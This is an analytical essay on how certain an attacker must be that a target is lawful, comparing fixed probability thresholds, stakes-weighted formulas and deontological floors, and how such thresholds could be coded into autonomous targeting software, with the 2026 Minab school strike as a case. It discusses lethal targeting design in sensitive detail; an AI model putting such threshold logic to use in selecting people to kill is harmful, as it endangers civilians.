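Corn's standard rises with the strength of the presumption that the target is protected. It is higher for people than for property because armies take over buildings more often than civilians join the fighting, and because an attack aimed at a person always puts a life at risk. Far from the battlefield, commanders have to judge people by their habits over time, which makes mistakes more likely.

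The lowest tier allows templated fire, in which artillery shells a place where the enemy is likely to be, although nobody has seen anyone there. Commanders might shell a valley because the enemy's doctrine favours placing guns in valleys. Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt for every target would rule out templated fire. Other scholars had proposed that standard for strikes far from the battlefield, but Corn rejects it there too, as a vague courtroom concept.

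The analogy with policing is hardest to defend in the lowest tier. The police can frisk someone on reasonable suspicion because a frisk is brief and does limited harm if they are wrong, whereas a shell may kill. Corn answers that in war the standard should depend on the target's presumed status instead of the severity of the act. But the commander must then know the target's status before choosing a standard, and status is often what is in doubt. Suppose a program labels a figure in a wood as a soldier. If the commander accepts the label, reasonable suspicion is enough to attack. If the commander starts from the possibility that the figure is a civilian, the evidence must show that the figure is more likely than not taking part in the fighting. Accepting a wrong label would therefore lower the standard for civilians mistaken for soldiers, who most need a high one. Limiting the lowest tier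 to areas with few civilians reduces this danger but does not remove it.

The top tier is also unclear. Corn describes clear and convincing evidence as information that "excludes all other rational conclusions", which is almost how he defines proof beyond a reasonable doubt earlier in the article. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* gives the term the weaker meaning of "highly probable", and a commander could not tell which meaning Corn intends.

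Corn does not claim that the tiers would remove subjective judgement, and he still relies on commanders' good faith. He expects the greatest benefit to come after an attack, when investigators could ask whether the information available at the time met a known standard, instead of judging the commander by the result.

### The percentages judges give

Two surveys asked judges to express legal standards as percentages. In 1981 the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all active, senior and retired federal judges, and 195 completed it (McCauliff 1982, *Burdens of Proof*). *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a later survey of 124 judges, all but three from state courts, who filled in forms at training conferences between December 2007 and April 2012.

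| Standard | Average, 1981 | Average, 2007–2012 | Within one standard deviation of the later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% | 20–65% |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% | 33–66% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% | 49–60% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% | 63–84% |

The last column shows how much the judges disagreed. If their answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would fall within the range shown. The judges largely agreed about preponderance, which is usually defined in nearly numerical terms as "more likely than not". They agreed much less about the two lower standards. In McCauliff's survey, answers for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%.

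Corn's tiers would be hard to turn into software settings because, in the later survey, the averages for the lowest three tiers are only 12 percentage points apart and their ranges overlap heavily. One judge might set the threshold at 65% for a warehouse and another at 52% for a person, which would reverse the order Corn intended.

The averages also conflict with Vestner's figures. In both surveys, Corn's two lower tiers average below Vestner's 50% minimum, though probable cause is only 0.3 points below it in the later survey. All four tiers average below 80%. If the top tier meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt, it would be about 90%, the average for that standard in both surveys. If the averages are used as thresholds, the drone crew that put the chance of a roadside bomb at 75% could fire under Corn's third tier but not under an 80% rule.

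With a threshold of 50%, fewer than half of all strikes would be mistaken, because many targets would be well above it. In the invented calibration test of 1,000 buildings described earlier, only 52% of the buildings in the lowest band were military stores, but about 70% of the whole list were. An army that attacked all 1,000 would hit roughly 300 ordinary buildings.

The judges were thinking about searches and trials, and nobody asked them how certain a soldier should be before killing someone. Some of McCauliff's respondents objected to the exercise itself, complaining that percentages were mechanical, unrealistic and unknown to the law. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), one of the cases Corn relies on, the Supreme Court similarly called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

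In that case, police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and arrested all three. The court upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger because it was reasonable to infer that any or all of them knew about the drugs. Corn concludes that a fair probability can be one chance in several. If just one man had known, the chance that it was any particular one of them would have been only one in three. By the same reasoning, an army that knew one of three houses held rockets might claim probable cause to strike each of them.

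### Writing a threshold into software

Vestner takes the idea that a system could compute certainty from sensor data from *"Out of the Loop"*, a 2013 article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. An invented example shows one simple way to do this. A program searches for rocket launchers in an area where one large vehicle in five is a launcher, so the initial odds are 1 to 4. It detects a shape that is six times as common among launchers as among ordinary lorries, and a heat pattern that is three times as common. Multiplying the initial odds by six and then by three gives odds of 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%.

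With a threshold of 0.80, the program recommends an attack. Using the shape alone, the odds would be 6 to 4, or 60%, and the program would not recommend one. If only one vehicle in ten were a launcher, both readings together would give just 67%. The threshold takes a single line of code, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the probabilities compared with it. Multiplying the readings is also valid only if they are independent, which they may not be if a lorry with a large engine resembles a launcher in both shape and heat.

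Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a more complete design in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, presented at an online workshop in 2022. The first part of their hypothetical system uses machine learning to interpret sensor data, list the possible attacks and predict their results. The second part applies explicit rules that reject an attack if it uses a weapon that a treaty bans, falls short of the commander's goals, or has an expected civilian harm that is too high relative to its military advantage. The system ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage. Lawyers could read and check the rules, which they could not do with a neural network.

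None of these explicit rules tests for doubt about whether the target is lawful. Kwik and colleagues treat distinction as an essential legal requirement but concede that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult for software. They expect easier tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, to become feasible sooner.

A developer could add a rule that rejects any target whose estimated probability of being lawful is below *t*. Engineers could then prove that the system never recommends a target scored below 0.80, and a log could record the value of *t* on any given day. The proof would not show that 80% of the targets scored 0.80 were lawful, so the rule and the learned component that produces the scores need different checks. Kwik and colleagues propose formal and legal analysis for the rules and statistical testing for the learned component, with each tested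 for its intended purpose.

The effect of a threshold also depends on where in the targeting process it applies. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how NATO staff narrow down possible targets through a series of political, operational, intelligence and legal filters. Sari expects autonomous weapons to perform only some of the later steps, such as comparing an object with a profile that operators have already chosen. A threshold inside the weapon would then apply only to how well the object fits the profile. Suppose operators are 85% sure that a certain type of lorry on a certain road carries rockets, and the weapon assigns a 90% probability to having found one. If no other lorries carry rockets, the chance that this one does is about 77%, which is below an 80% threshold that each estimate would pass separately.

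Some of the filters are also hard to express in code. Sari notes that staff have to judge how credible each piece of intelligence is, and that this judgement is difficult to formalise. If a neighbour reports that soldiers have rented the warehouse, someone has to choose a number for the neighbour's reliability before the program can use the report.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the answer in advance, and standards, which leave it to judgement in each case. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The word "doubt" in AP I sets a standard, and a threshold of 0.80 would turn it into a rule. Townley (2017) says in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future* that international criminal tribunals have pushed the law of war towards standards, and thinks the public now wants clearer rules, which outsiders could apply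 without secret military information.

The main argument for a numerical threshold is consistency. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* warns that when judges disagree about what a standard means, the same facts produce different rulings. It also cites mock trials by Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in which changing the verbal definition of the burden of proof did not affect verdicts. When the researchers expressed the burden as 51%, 71% or 91%, the higher figures led to more acquittals. If officers behave like those mock jurors, changing a number in the rules of engagement would affect their decisions more than redefining "reasonable certainty".

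A number also gives a reviewer something to check. In a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., appeal judges voted two to one to reverse a finding that a boy was guilty of robbery. The finding rested solely on the evidence of the victim, who rated her certainty that he was one of the robbers at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority relied partly on Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), a study in which judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 90% on average. The dissenting judge called looking for such a number "a search for fool's gold". He had a point, since the victim's "seven or eight" was not a measured probability. But if she had said only that she was "very certain", the appeal judges would have had less reason to question the finding.

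The judges who tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina treated artillery shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as unlawful attacks. By that measure, 4.5% of the attacks were unlawful, as Townley recounts, and the judges inferred criminal intent. Critics objected that the judges had assessed the attacks by their effects and not by what the commander knew or intended. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre test because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it, and acquitted Gotovina. A threshold for targeting software would avoid the critics' objection because it concerns the information available before an attack, but it could be just as arbitrary as the 200-metre test.

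### Tribe's objection to trial by mathematics

The American law professor Laurence Tribe made the best-known case against such numbers in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He accepted that mathematics could help a court find the truth, but warned that it could overwhelm the other evidence, and criticised using probability formulas to reach a verdict. McCauliff describes a further objection, that if a judge told jurors to convict at 95%, the court would be openly accepting a risk of convicting innocent people. Tribe thought this would weaken the symbolic force of "beyond a reasonable doubt" and lead jurors to apply a lower standard than they should.

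One critic replied that mathematics makes people think rigorously and precisely. McCauliff argues that ambiguous verbal standards confuse the people who apply them and endanger the rights they are meant to protect. Federal judge Jack Weinstein thought that even a somewhat arbitrary percentage could be justified if it made decisions more uniform. Richard Posner, another federal judge, was closer to Tribe, writing in 1988 that numerical probabilities help with investments and gambling but probably not with jury deliberations. The mock trials suggest that jurors respond to a high number, but they do not show whether a jury told "91%" is as careful as one told "beyond a reasonable doubt".

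Tribe's first worry applies readily to targeting. An officer may give more weight to a score of 0.87 than to a vague report that a family has moved into the warehouse, because the score looks exact. His second worry may apply too, if officers become more willing to fire once they know that, under their orders, one error in five is acceptable.

One reply to Tribe works better for software than for juries. A court can refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt and let each juror interpret the phrase, but a program that decides which buildings to show an officer has a threshold even if the government never mentions it. Keeping the threshold secret would preserve the symbolism, but engineers would still be choosing how much risk to accept.

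### When the minimum becomes enough

A fixed threshold can discourage further checks once a target has passed it. Suppose a warehouse scores 0.81 when the minimum is 0.80, and an officer can either send another drone to check it or approve the strike immediately. If investigators will later ask only whether the score met the minimum, the officer gains nothing by waiting and may lose the target. This is an inference from incentives, but it fits the Israeli officers' account of Lavender, in which checks on a listed name often took about 20 seconds.

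Staff could also reach the threshold by scoring more images of the same building and keeping the highest score. In the first section's invented test, 5% of ordinary buildings scored at least 0.80. If analysts scored ten independent images of an ordinary building, the chance that at least one would reach 0.80 would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Images of the same building are not fully independent, so the real increase would be smaller. A force that sets a threshold therefore needs a rule about which images count and how to combine their scores.

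A force could reduce these problems by using the number only as a floor in its rules of engagement. Nobody could attack based on a score below 0.80, and an officer would still have to decide whether too much doubt remained about a target scoring at or above 0.80. Investigators could find violations of the floor in the system's log, but it would be much harder to establish whether an officer who approved a target at 0.81 had thought about the remaining doubt.

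## Thresholds that vary with the stakes

A fixed threshold does not account for the stakes of an attack. If the threshold is 80%, an officer may not fire on a vehicle that is 78% likely to be a rocket launcher, even if its rockets could hit a town within minutes, but may approve a strike on a shed that is 82% likely to hold army tents. Many military lawyers therefore think that the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the harm that would result from mistakenly attacking a civilian and from mistakenly sparing a lawful target. Schmitt and Schauss expressed this view as a set of formulas.

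### The formula

In their framework, an attack on a doubtful target becomes lawful when:

VDE × PDE > VUH × PUH

The left side is the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. The right side is the value of the harm that a misidentification would do, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Two more formulas break the probabilities down:

PDE = PTI × PKD × NKD

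PUH = PTM × PKD

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VDE | Value of the desired effect |
| PDE | Probability of achieving the desired effect |
| VUH | Value given to unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects |
| PUH | Probability of that harm |
| PTI | Probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly |
| PKD | Probability that the attack kills or damages whatever it is aimed at |
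| NKD | Strength of the link between that death or damage and the desired effect |
| PTM | Probability that the supposed target is really a protected person or object |

Schmitt and Schauss illustrate this with an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. VDE is the value of what his death would achieve at that moment, such as disrupting the group's orders during a battle, so it can change from day to day. PTI is high if a drone has just filmed him walking in, and lower if an informant said several days ago that he would be there. PKD depends on the weapon and the building, since he is more likely to die on the top floor or in a wooden house. NKD is high if the attacker needs only a few hours of confusion, but low if the attacker hopes to cripple the group and a capable deputy would soon take over.

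Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically because they think nobody can express the value of an effect mathematically, though competent commanders usually have a sense of how much a target matters. They leave it to the reasonable commander to judge when there is enough certainty. Doubt about the target's identity affects both sides of the formula by lowering the strike's expected benefit and raising its expected harm.

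### The threshold it implies

Programmers who wanted to use this framework would need the number that Schmitt and Schauss decline to give. They could derive one with two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every misidentified target is protected, so that if *p* is the probability of a correct identification, the probability of hitting a protected person or object by mistake is 1 − *p*. The second is that the weapon is equally likely to destroy a right or a wrong target, so PKD is the same on both sides and cancels out. Writing *V* for the value of the effect, *H* for the harm of an error and *N* for the link, the condition becomes:

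*p* × *N* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *N* × *V*)

| Value of the effect compared with the harm of an error | Threshold if *N* = 1 | Threshold if *N* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 89% |
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| Four times | 20% | 33% |
| Nine times | 10% | 18% |

Vestner's 50% minimum is therefore the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad and *N* is 1.

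The formula's assumptions can fail. As Schmitt and Schauss point out, a hardened military building may survive a bomb that would flatten a civilian one. Suppose a building could be either a bunker or a house, and the bomb has a 40% chance of destroying it if it is a bunker but an 80% chance if it is a house. The threshold for equal values then rises from 50% to 67%. The error can also be less serious than the formula assumes. If the man in the building is another fighter rather than the commander, the attacker has wasted a bomb but has not hit anyone the law protects.

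The drone crew that put the chance of a roadside bomb at 75% could fire if the benefit of killing a bomber were more than a third of the harm of killing a farmer. A missile achieves little more than a radio call would while the convoy is far off, but several lives may depend on the strike once the trucks are on the bend and out of contact.

### Attacking someone who is probably a civilian

At a threshold of 20%, an army could attack a man who was four times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The threshold would fall further, to 1%, if the effect were worth 99 times the harm.

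In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) had already made this objection to the "Balancing Approach", the article's term for making the required certainty depend on military and humanitarian considerations. Haque argues that in many situations this approach would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

Schmitt and Schauss do not say that an attacker may strike when the target is probably not a lawful one. They write that disrupting an enemy's command during a battle may justify an attack despite a significant likelihood of misidentification, which could mean 30% or 80%. But their formula does not stop the threshold from falling below 50%. Neither does the ban on attacks based on speculation, which they accept, because an attacker can have solid evidence that a target has a one-in-five chance of being lawful.

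The legal sources mostly support a higher minimum. The judges in *Galić* held that an attack is prohibited when it is not reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant. A gambler can reasonably bet on a horse with a 20% chance of winning if the prize is large enough, but cannot reasonably believe that the horse will win. Similarly, a target's value may make a strike worth the risk without making it reasonable to believe that the target is a combatant.

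Schmitt has also supported a minimum that rules out the 20% threshold. His 2016 proposal with Hathaway and Lederman would have required attackers to presume civilian status whenever most of the evidence pointed to it. Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) argues that this matches longstanding American practice. It cites the US military's report on its 2015 airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The report concluded that the site "should have been presumed to be a civilian compound" until someone confirmed that it was a lawful target.

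The 2016 proposal and the 2019 formula are compatible if 50% is a floor. The required certainty could then rise above 50% for a low-value target but could never fall below 50% for a high-value one. Schmitt and Schauss do not include such a floor in their article.

### Haque's floor

Haque's alternative is deontological, which means that it rests on duties that limit what people may do even for a good result. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone whom the soldier believes to be a civilian, or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. In the 2017 book *Law and Morality at War*, Haque raised this floor slightly. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, the belief now needs decisive evidence, which has two parts:

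- The signs that the law allows an attack on this person are clearly stronger than the signs that it forbids one.
- The evidence is weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all, instead of suspending judgement.

An anonymous tip that a baker is a bomb-maker, with no other evidence either way, might meet the first condition but would fail the second. A program that reported only a probability could not show whether the second condition was met.

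Above the floor, Haque also lets the required certainty depend on the harm that errors would cause, but gives more moral weight to mistakenly attacking a civilian than to mistakenly sparing a fighter. The first kills an innocent person, while the second fails to prevent whatever the fighter does next, and most people think it worse to drown a stranger than to fail to rescue one. Haque would count the mistaken attack as worse even if each mistake led to one innocent death.

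A simple way to model this is to multiply *H* by a weight. Haque gives no number, so the weight of three below is only an illustration.

| Value of the effect compared with the harm of an error | Formula alone | Killing weighted three times | Weighted, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times | 20% | 43% | Above 50% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| One quarter | 80% | 92% | 92% |

The floor affects the requirement only for valuable targets. For other targets, the requirement depends mostly on the weight. The weight is also why, in Haque's theory, the requirement rises quickly as a target's value falls.

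Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a floor but wants to base it on the preponderance of the evidence, because relying on soldiers' beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. This version suits software better, since a program has no beliefs. Ferzan also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die by applying it again above the floor.

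That criticism is stronger for valuable targets than for minor ones. If the target's value is four times the harm, the floor raises the requirement from 20% to more than 50%, which already favours the civilian. If the value and the harm are equal, the formula already gives 50%, so a 50% floor adds nothing. Killing a civilian then counts for no more than losing the military effect, so someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die would still need the weight.

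In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque applies the theory to a real strike. On 21 September 2015, the US-led coalition bombed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four of them. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone video spread over three days, and intelligence that Islamic State was using a building next door. The video showed unarmed men opening and closing a gate for cars, but no women or children. Analysts interpreted this as "access control". Haque argues that the scenes were equally consistent with a family home, so they should not have made anyone more confident that the target was military.

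Haque thinks the evidence did not reach the floor, which the article describes as "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". But Haque thinks the balancing approach would have forbidden the strike too. The coalition's report did not describe the buildings' military value, and the coalition had left them alone for weeks without any apparent disadvantage. The strike risked destroying two homes and killing at least seven civilian men. Both approaches can therefore rule out a strike based on weak evidence, so the case does not help to choose between them.

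### A commander, a clerk and three armed men

The approaches differ most over the suspected commander. Suppose an informant's old report gives a 40% chance that he is in the house, and that otherwise a civilian lives there. If killing him is worth four times the harm of killing the civilian, the formula permits the strike, even if a deputy would soon take over and *N* is only 0.5. Haque's theory prohibits it because the house is more likely to contain a civilian. If live video raised the chance to 85%, the attack would satisfy the formula and could also reach Haque's floor.

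Meeting the minimum threshold may not be enough. In Schmitt and Schauss's account of the theory, a reasonable belief might justify attacking an insurgent leader if the attacker cannot wait for better information. But Haque also requires "conclusive reason" for targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, except in rare cases. Killing a commander asleep at home on a reasonable belief alone would have to be one of those exceptions, presumably because of the attacks he was directing.

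A clerk who keeps an armed group's payroll is a much less valuable target. If the benefit of killing him is a tenth as large as the harm of killing a civilian, the formula gives a threshold of about 91%. Haque would require near-certainty, so the two approaches nearly agree. Both would also allow an attacker who was completely sure to strike, because the formula doesn't depend on the target's value when there is no chance of a mistake. The ICRC would reject both answers. It allows attacks at any time only on members whose lasting role is to fight, so better evidence that the man is a clerk would be evidence that he is not a lawful target.

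In Haque's example of three armed men, how certain a soldier must be before attacking depends on the threat the men pose. If they pose no immediate threat to anyone, the soldier may attack only when reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is the highest of Haque's levels of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, the soldier needs to be reasonably confident of it. If they seem about to attack a substantially greater number, reasonable belief, the lowest level, is enough.

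Whether the formula allows an attack on the men who pose no immediate threat depends on the value of killing them. In the invented district described earlier, 40% of the men who carried rifles were fighters. If that is all the soldier knows about these men, the formula allows the attack only if its effect is worth more than one and a half times the harm of killing three civilians. A commander who thinks any fighter left alive will kill several people later could easily value it that highly, but one who thinks most fighters in the district never fire a shot would not.

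The last version is the hardest for Haque. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the men are about to shoot 20 people on a bus, and a 60% chance that they are guards on their way to work. On average, firing would save eight passengers (40% of 20) and kill 1.8 innocent guards (60% of three). Haque's floor still forbids firing, because the soldier does not have good reason to believe that the men are attackers. Haque can answer that firing would mean killing the guards, while holding fire would only mean failing to save the passengers. This answer becomes harder to accept as the number of passengers grows. Ferzan's preponderance threshold would also forbid the shot, but Ferzan deliberately leaves aside how to add up the people on each side.

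### Risk to one's own troops

In the formula, protecting one's own soldiers counts as part of the desired effect, so a threat to them lowers the certainty required. The British caveat about protecting troops supports this, as do the ICRC's guidance and the 2023 US manual, which both list danger to the attacker's forces among the relevant circumstances. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Nasu and Watts quote the lawyer Bill Boothby's view that an object's dubious character "may well be sufficient" to justify attacking it when the danger is a surprise attack.

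Taken literally, the formula could let this factor outweigh all the others. Suppose a small boat with two people aboard speeds towards a warship with a crew of 200 and does not answer the radio. If a bomb on the boat would kill everyone on the ship, and each life counts equally, the crew could fire once the probability of an attack reached about 1%, a threshold that almost any unidentified boat would meet.

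Under Haque's theory, soldiers must either take as much risk as they need to reach the required level of certainty or hold their fire. Once they reach it, they must take further precautions unless these would increase their own risk substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. For example, soldiers would have to move closer to a house if this added one percentage point to their own risk of death and took ten points off a civilian's. They would also have to move if both figures were five points, because their own risk would not rise by substantially more than the civilian's fell. They would not have to move if this added ten points to their own risk and took only one off the civilian's.

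Ferzan replies that combatants owe one another associative duties, the special duties people have to those close to them, such as family or comrades. A soldier who lets a comrade die therefore fails in a stronger duty than a bystander who lets a stranger die, so the difference between killing and letting die should matter little. But special duties do not usually permit killing outsiders. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to save her own.

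Danger to one's own troops is often not a factor for drones and other uncrewed weapons. A drone that flies lower for a clearer picture puts only the drone at risk. In such cases, danger to troops can lower the certainty required only if some of them are near the target, as they were with the convoy.

### Whether the asymmetry belongs in the law

Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings concepts from "extra-legal disciplines" into the law. They think their own balancing is closer to existing law and to how states and the ICRC describe it. Haque's article does go beyond existing law in places, since it ends by proposing new legal rules and model rules of engagement along with new interpretations of old rules.

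The objection is stronger against the theory's weighting of killing over letting die than against its floor. No manual or judgment discussed so far requires soldiers to count killing as several times worse. The floor has better legal support, in *Galić* and in the proposal that Schmitt signed. The doubt rule is also lopsided, because it requires an attacker who cannot decide whether someone is a fighter to spare that person. Haque's moral argument offers one reason for this asymmetry.

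Schmitt and Schauss borrow the formula's comparison from proportionality rather than from the articles on doubt, which do not mention the target's value. Some states seem to reject a standard that varies with the stakes. Haque reads the Dutch manual as requiring a high level of certainty that does not vary with the circumstances, and reports that Spain has a similar "any doubt" standard. The US and Norwegian manuals support taking the stakes into account, but neither indicates that the two kinds of error should have equal weight.

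### Who would assign the values

A programmer could replace the constant *t* with *H* / (*H* + *N* × *V*) in a few minutes, but someone would have to supply the values, and small disagreements would matter. If one officer thinks a target is worth as much as the harm of an error and another thinks it is worth twice as much, their thresholds are 50% and 33%. No later test could show which officer was right, whereas testers can, at least in principle, check the probability *p*.

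If the officer who wants to strike also assigns the target's value, a target that falls short of the test can easily be made to pass. Instead of looking for better evidence, the officer can decide that the target is more important than it first seemed. A force could prevent this by fixing values in advance for broad classes such as launchers, commanders and ordinary fighters. This would create tiers like Corn's, but based on the target's value instead of its presumed status. It would also lose much of the sensitivity to circumstances that led Schmitt and Schauss to propose a sliding scale.

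Political leaders can also change the values in the formula. More than a dozen current and former US national security personnel told Allam that the Trump administration had inflated threat assessments. An exaggerated threat increases *V* and so reduces the evidence an attacker needs, even if the written standard of certainty stays the same.

Armed forces already set limits on the civilian deaths they will accept in a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which assesses how language models choose military targets, draws on the American limit, the non-combatant casualty value, to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. Such limits would be dangerous as measures of a target's worth, because planners apply them only to targets they already believe to be lawful. Israeli officers described an allowance of 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant. If a program treated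 that number as the militant's value, it would need only a one-in-sixteen probability that a man was a militant, and could recommend men who were nearly 94% likely to be civilians. There is no evidence that anyone has used the figures this way.

### Distinction or proportionality

That misuse is an extreme example of a more general objection to the formula. Distinction protects civilians no matter how useful an attack would be, and military value is supposed to matter later, under proportionality. Considering it earlier seems to make a person's protection depend on how much the enemy wants to kill the fighter he resembles.

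Schmitt anticipated the complaint in a post for the Lieber Institute. He compares the sliding scale with proportionality but insists that it concerns only how an attacker verifies a target. The formula keeps part of the distinction. If the attacker knows that a person is a civilian, *p* is zero and no value can justify the attack. For objects, military advantage is already part of the legal definition of a lawful target. But the test under Article 52(2) is whether destroying the warehouse would bring a definite advantage, and nothing in it lets a larger advantage make up for weaker evidence about what is inside.

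Haque points to a second moral difference, between killing civilians intentionally and killing them unintentionally. In a proportionality case, the attacker aims at a fighter and foresees that a neighbour will die, while in a case of mistaken identity, the attacker aims at the person who turns out to be a civilian. The attacker in the second case means to kill that person and knows he might be a civilian, so the harm is "unintended", as Schmitt and Schauss call it, only in the sense that the attacker did not mean to kill a civilian.

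The sliding scale would also bring proportionality's own problems into distinction. At the conference that drafted AP I, some delegates complained that proportionality compares values with no common measure, and that attackers could always override civilian protection by claiming a large enough advantage. Schmitt and Schauss call these "fair concerns".

Using the same advantage in both tests can also justify too much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a man is the commander, whose death is worth four civilian lives, and a 70% chance that he is a civilian. The strike would also certainly kill one bystander. For simplicity, assume that harm is excessive if it exceeds the advantage.

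| Test | Expected advantage | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.7 | Passes |
| Proportionality, allowing for doubt about the man's identity | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 1 | Passes |
| Both harms together | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 1.7 | Fails |

The strike passes each test separately, even though it would do more harm than good on average. The attacker counts the same advantage, worth 1.2 lives, twice, first to excuse the doubt about the man and then to excuse the bystander's death. A single test that added the harms together would fix the double counting, but distinction would no longer be a separate rule. A floor of 50% would also stop this strike and keep the two rules separate.

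## The duty to verify after the threshold is met

Any threshold, fixed or variable, tests only the evidence that an attacker already has. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of AP I requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, which includes collecting more evidence where feasible. This duty makes no exception for targets that already look lawful. An officer with a well-calibrated 95% probability that a target is lawful can therefore still breach it by skipping an easy check.

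### Probability and weight of evidence

A probability does not show how much of the relevant information the attacker has gathered, which is called the weight of the evidence. Intelligence analysts report this separately, as confidence. Suppose an attacker estimates from a single satellite image that a warehouse is 85% likely to be a military store. The evidence has little weight, so further checks could change the estimate a great deal.

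Such checks can lower the probability that a target is lawful as well as raise it. Suppose an officer can also check the warehouse against recent maps and business records. This check flags 90% of protected sites and 10% of lawful targets. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 targets that are each 85% likely to be lawful.

| Result of the check | Lawful targets | Protected sites | Chance that a target with this result is lawful |
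|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 765 | 15 | 98% |
| Alarm | 85 | 135 | 39% |

With an 80% threshold, a force could attack all 1,000 targets without running the check, and would hit 150 protected sites. If it ran the check and attacked only the 780 targets that came back clear, it would hit 15 protected sites but delay or lose 85 lawful targets. The 85% figure does not show that the check is still undone. Before the officer runs it, the probabilities that would follow from its two possible results, weighted by how often each occurs, also average 85%.

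Raising the threshold to 90% would force the officer to run the check on these targets, because they would need a clear result to meet it. But a target that started at 95% would already meet the threshold without the check, even though an alarm would cut its probability to 68%. A better rule for software might be to require any available check that could bring the target below the threshold. With this check and an 80% threshold, the rule would cover every target with a starting probability below about 97%.

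Even that rule depends on a sound starting probability. A program that relies on an old record might assign a target a 99% probability and calculate that no check could change the decision.

### What states mean by "feasible"

When the United Kingdom joined AP I, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The treaty on mines and booby traps that the United States joined in 1999 defines feasible precautions in nearly the same words. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) lists the information, time and technical means available among the relevant factors.

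The duty is demanding but has limits. A six-hour check may be feasible for a bridge but not for a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. Military considerations, such as the need for a drone elsewhere or the risk of alerting the enemy, can also limit checking. Humanitarian considerations favor more checking, and they justify more for a building that may hold 200 people than for an empty shed.

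Much of what commanders can feasibly verify on the day of an attack depends on earlier preparation. Commanders who attack from a distance usually rely on intelligence services, but Völkerrechtsblog points out that they must still assess the information's reliability. It cites a report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. During that campaign, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had used an outdated map.

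### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The base was a lawful target, and the school building had once belonged to the base.

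Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. Erfan (2026), summarizing an investigation by Bloomberg in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that a satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings by 2018.

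The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the main US target database, which still classified the building as part of the base. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

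Officers at US Central Command reportedly took the strike coordinates from the old entry without checking whether it was current. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, following the staff cuts of 2025.

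The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, and Bloomberg's 2018 image already showed a playground. Old imagery may therefore be only part of the explanation, since someone also had to check whether the images still matched the label.

The school was in session when the missiles hit. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended target, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission counted two hits on the school, the second on the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security's analysis instead counts three strikes on the compound, the second on a prayer room where the principal had gathered the pupils.

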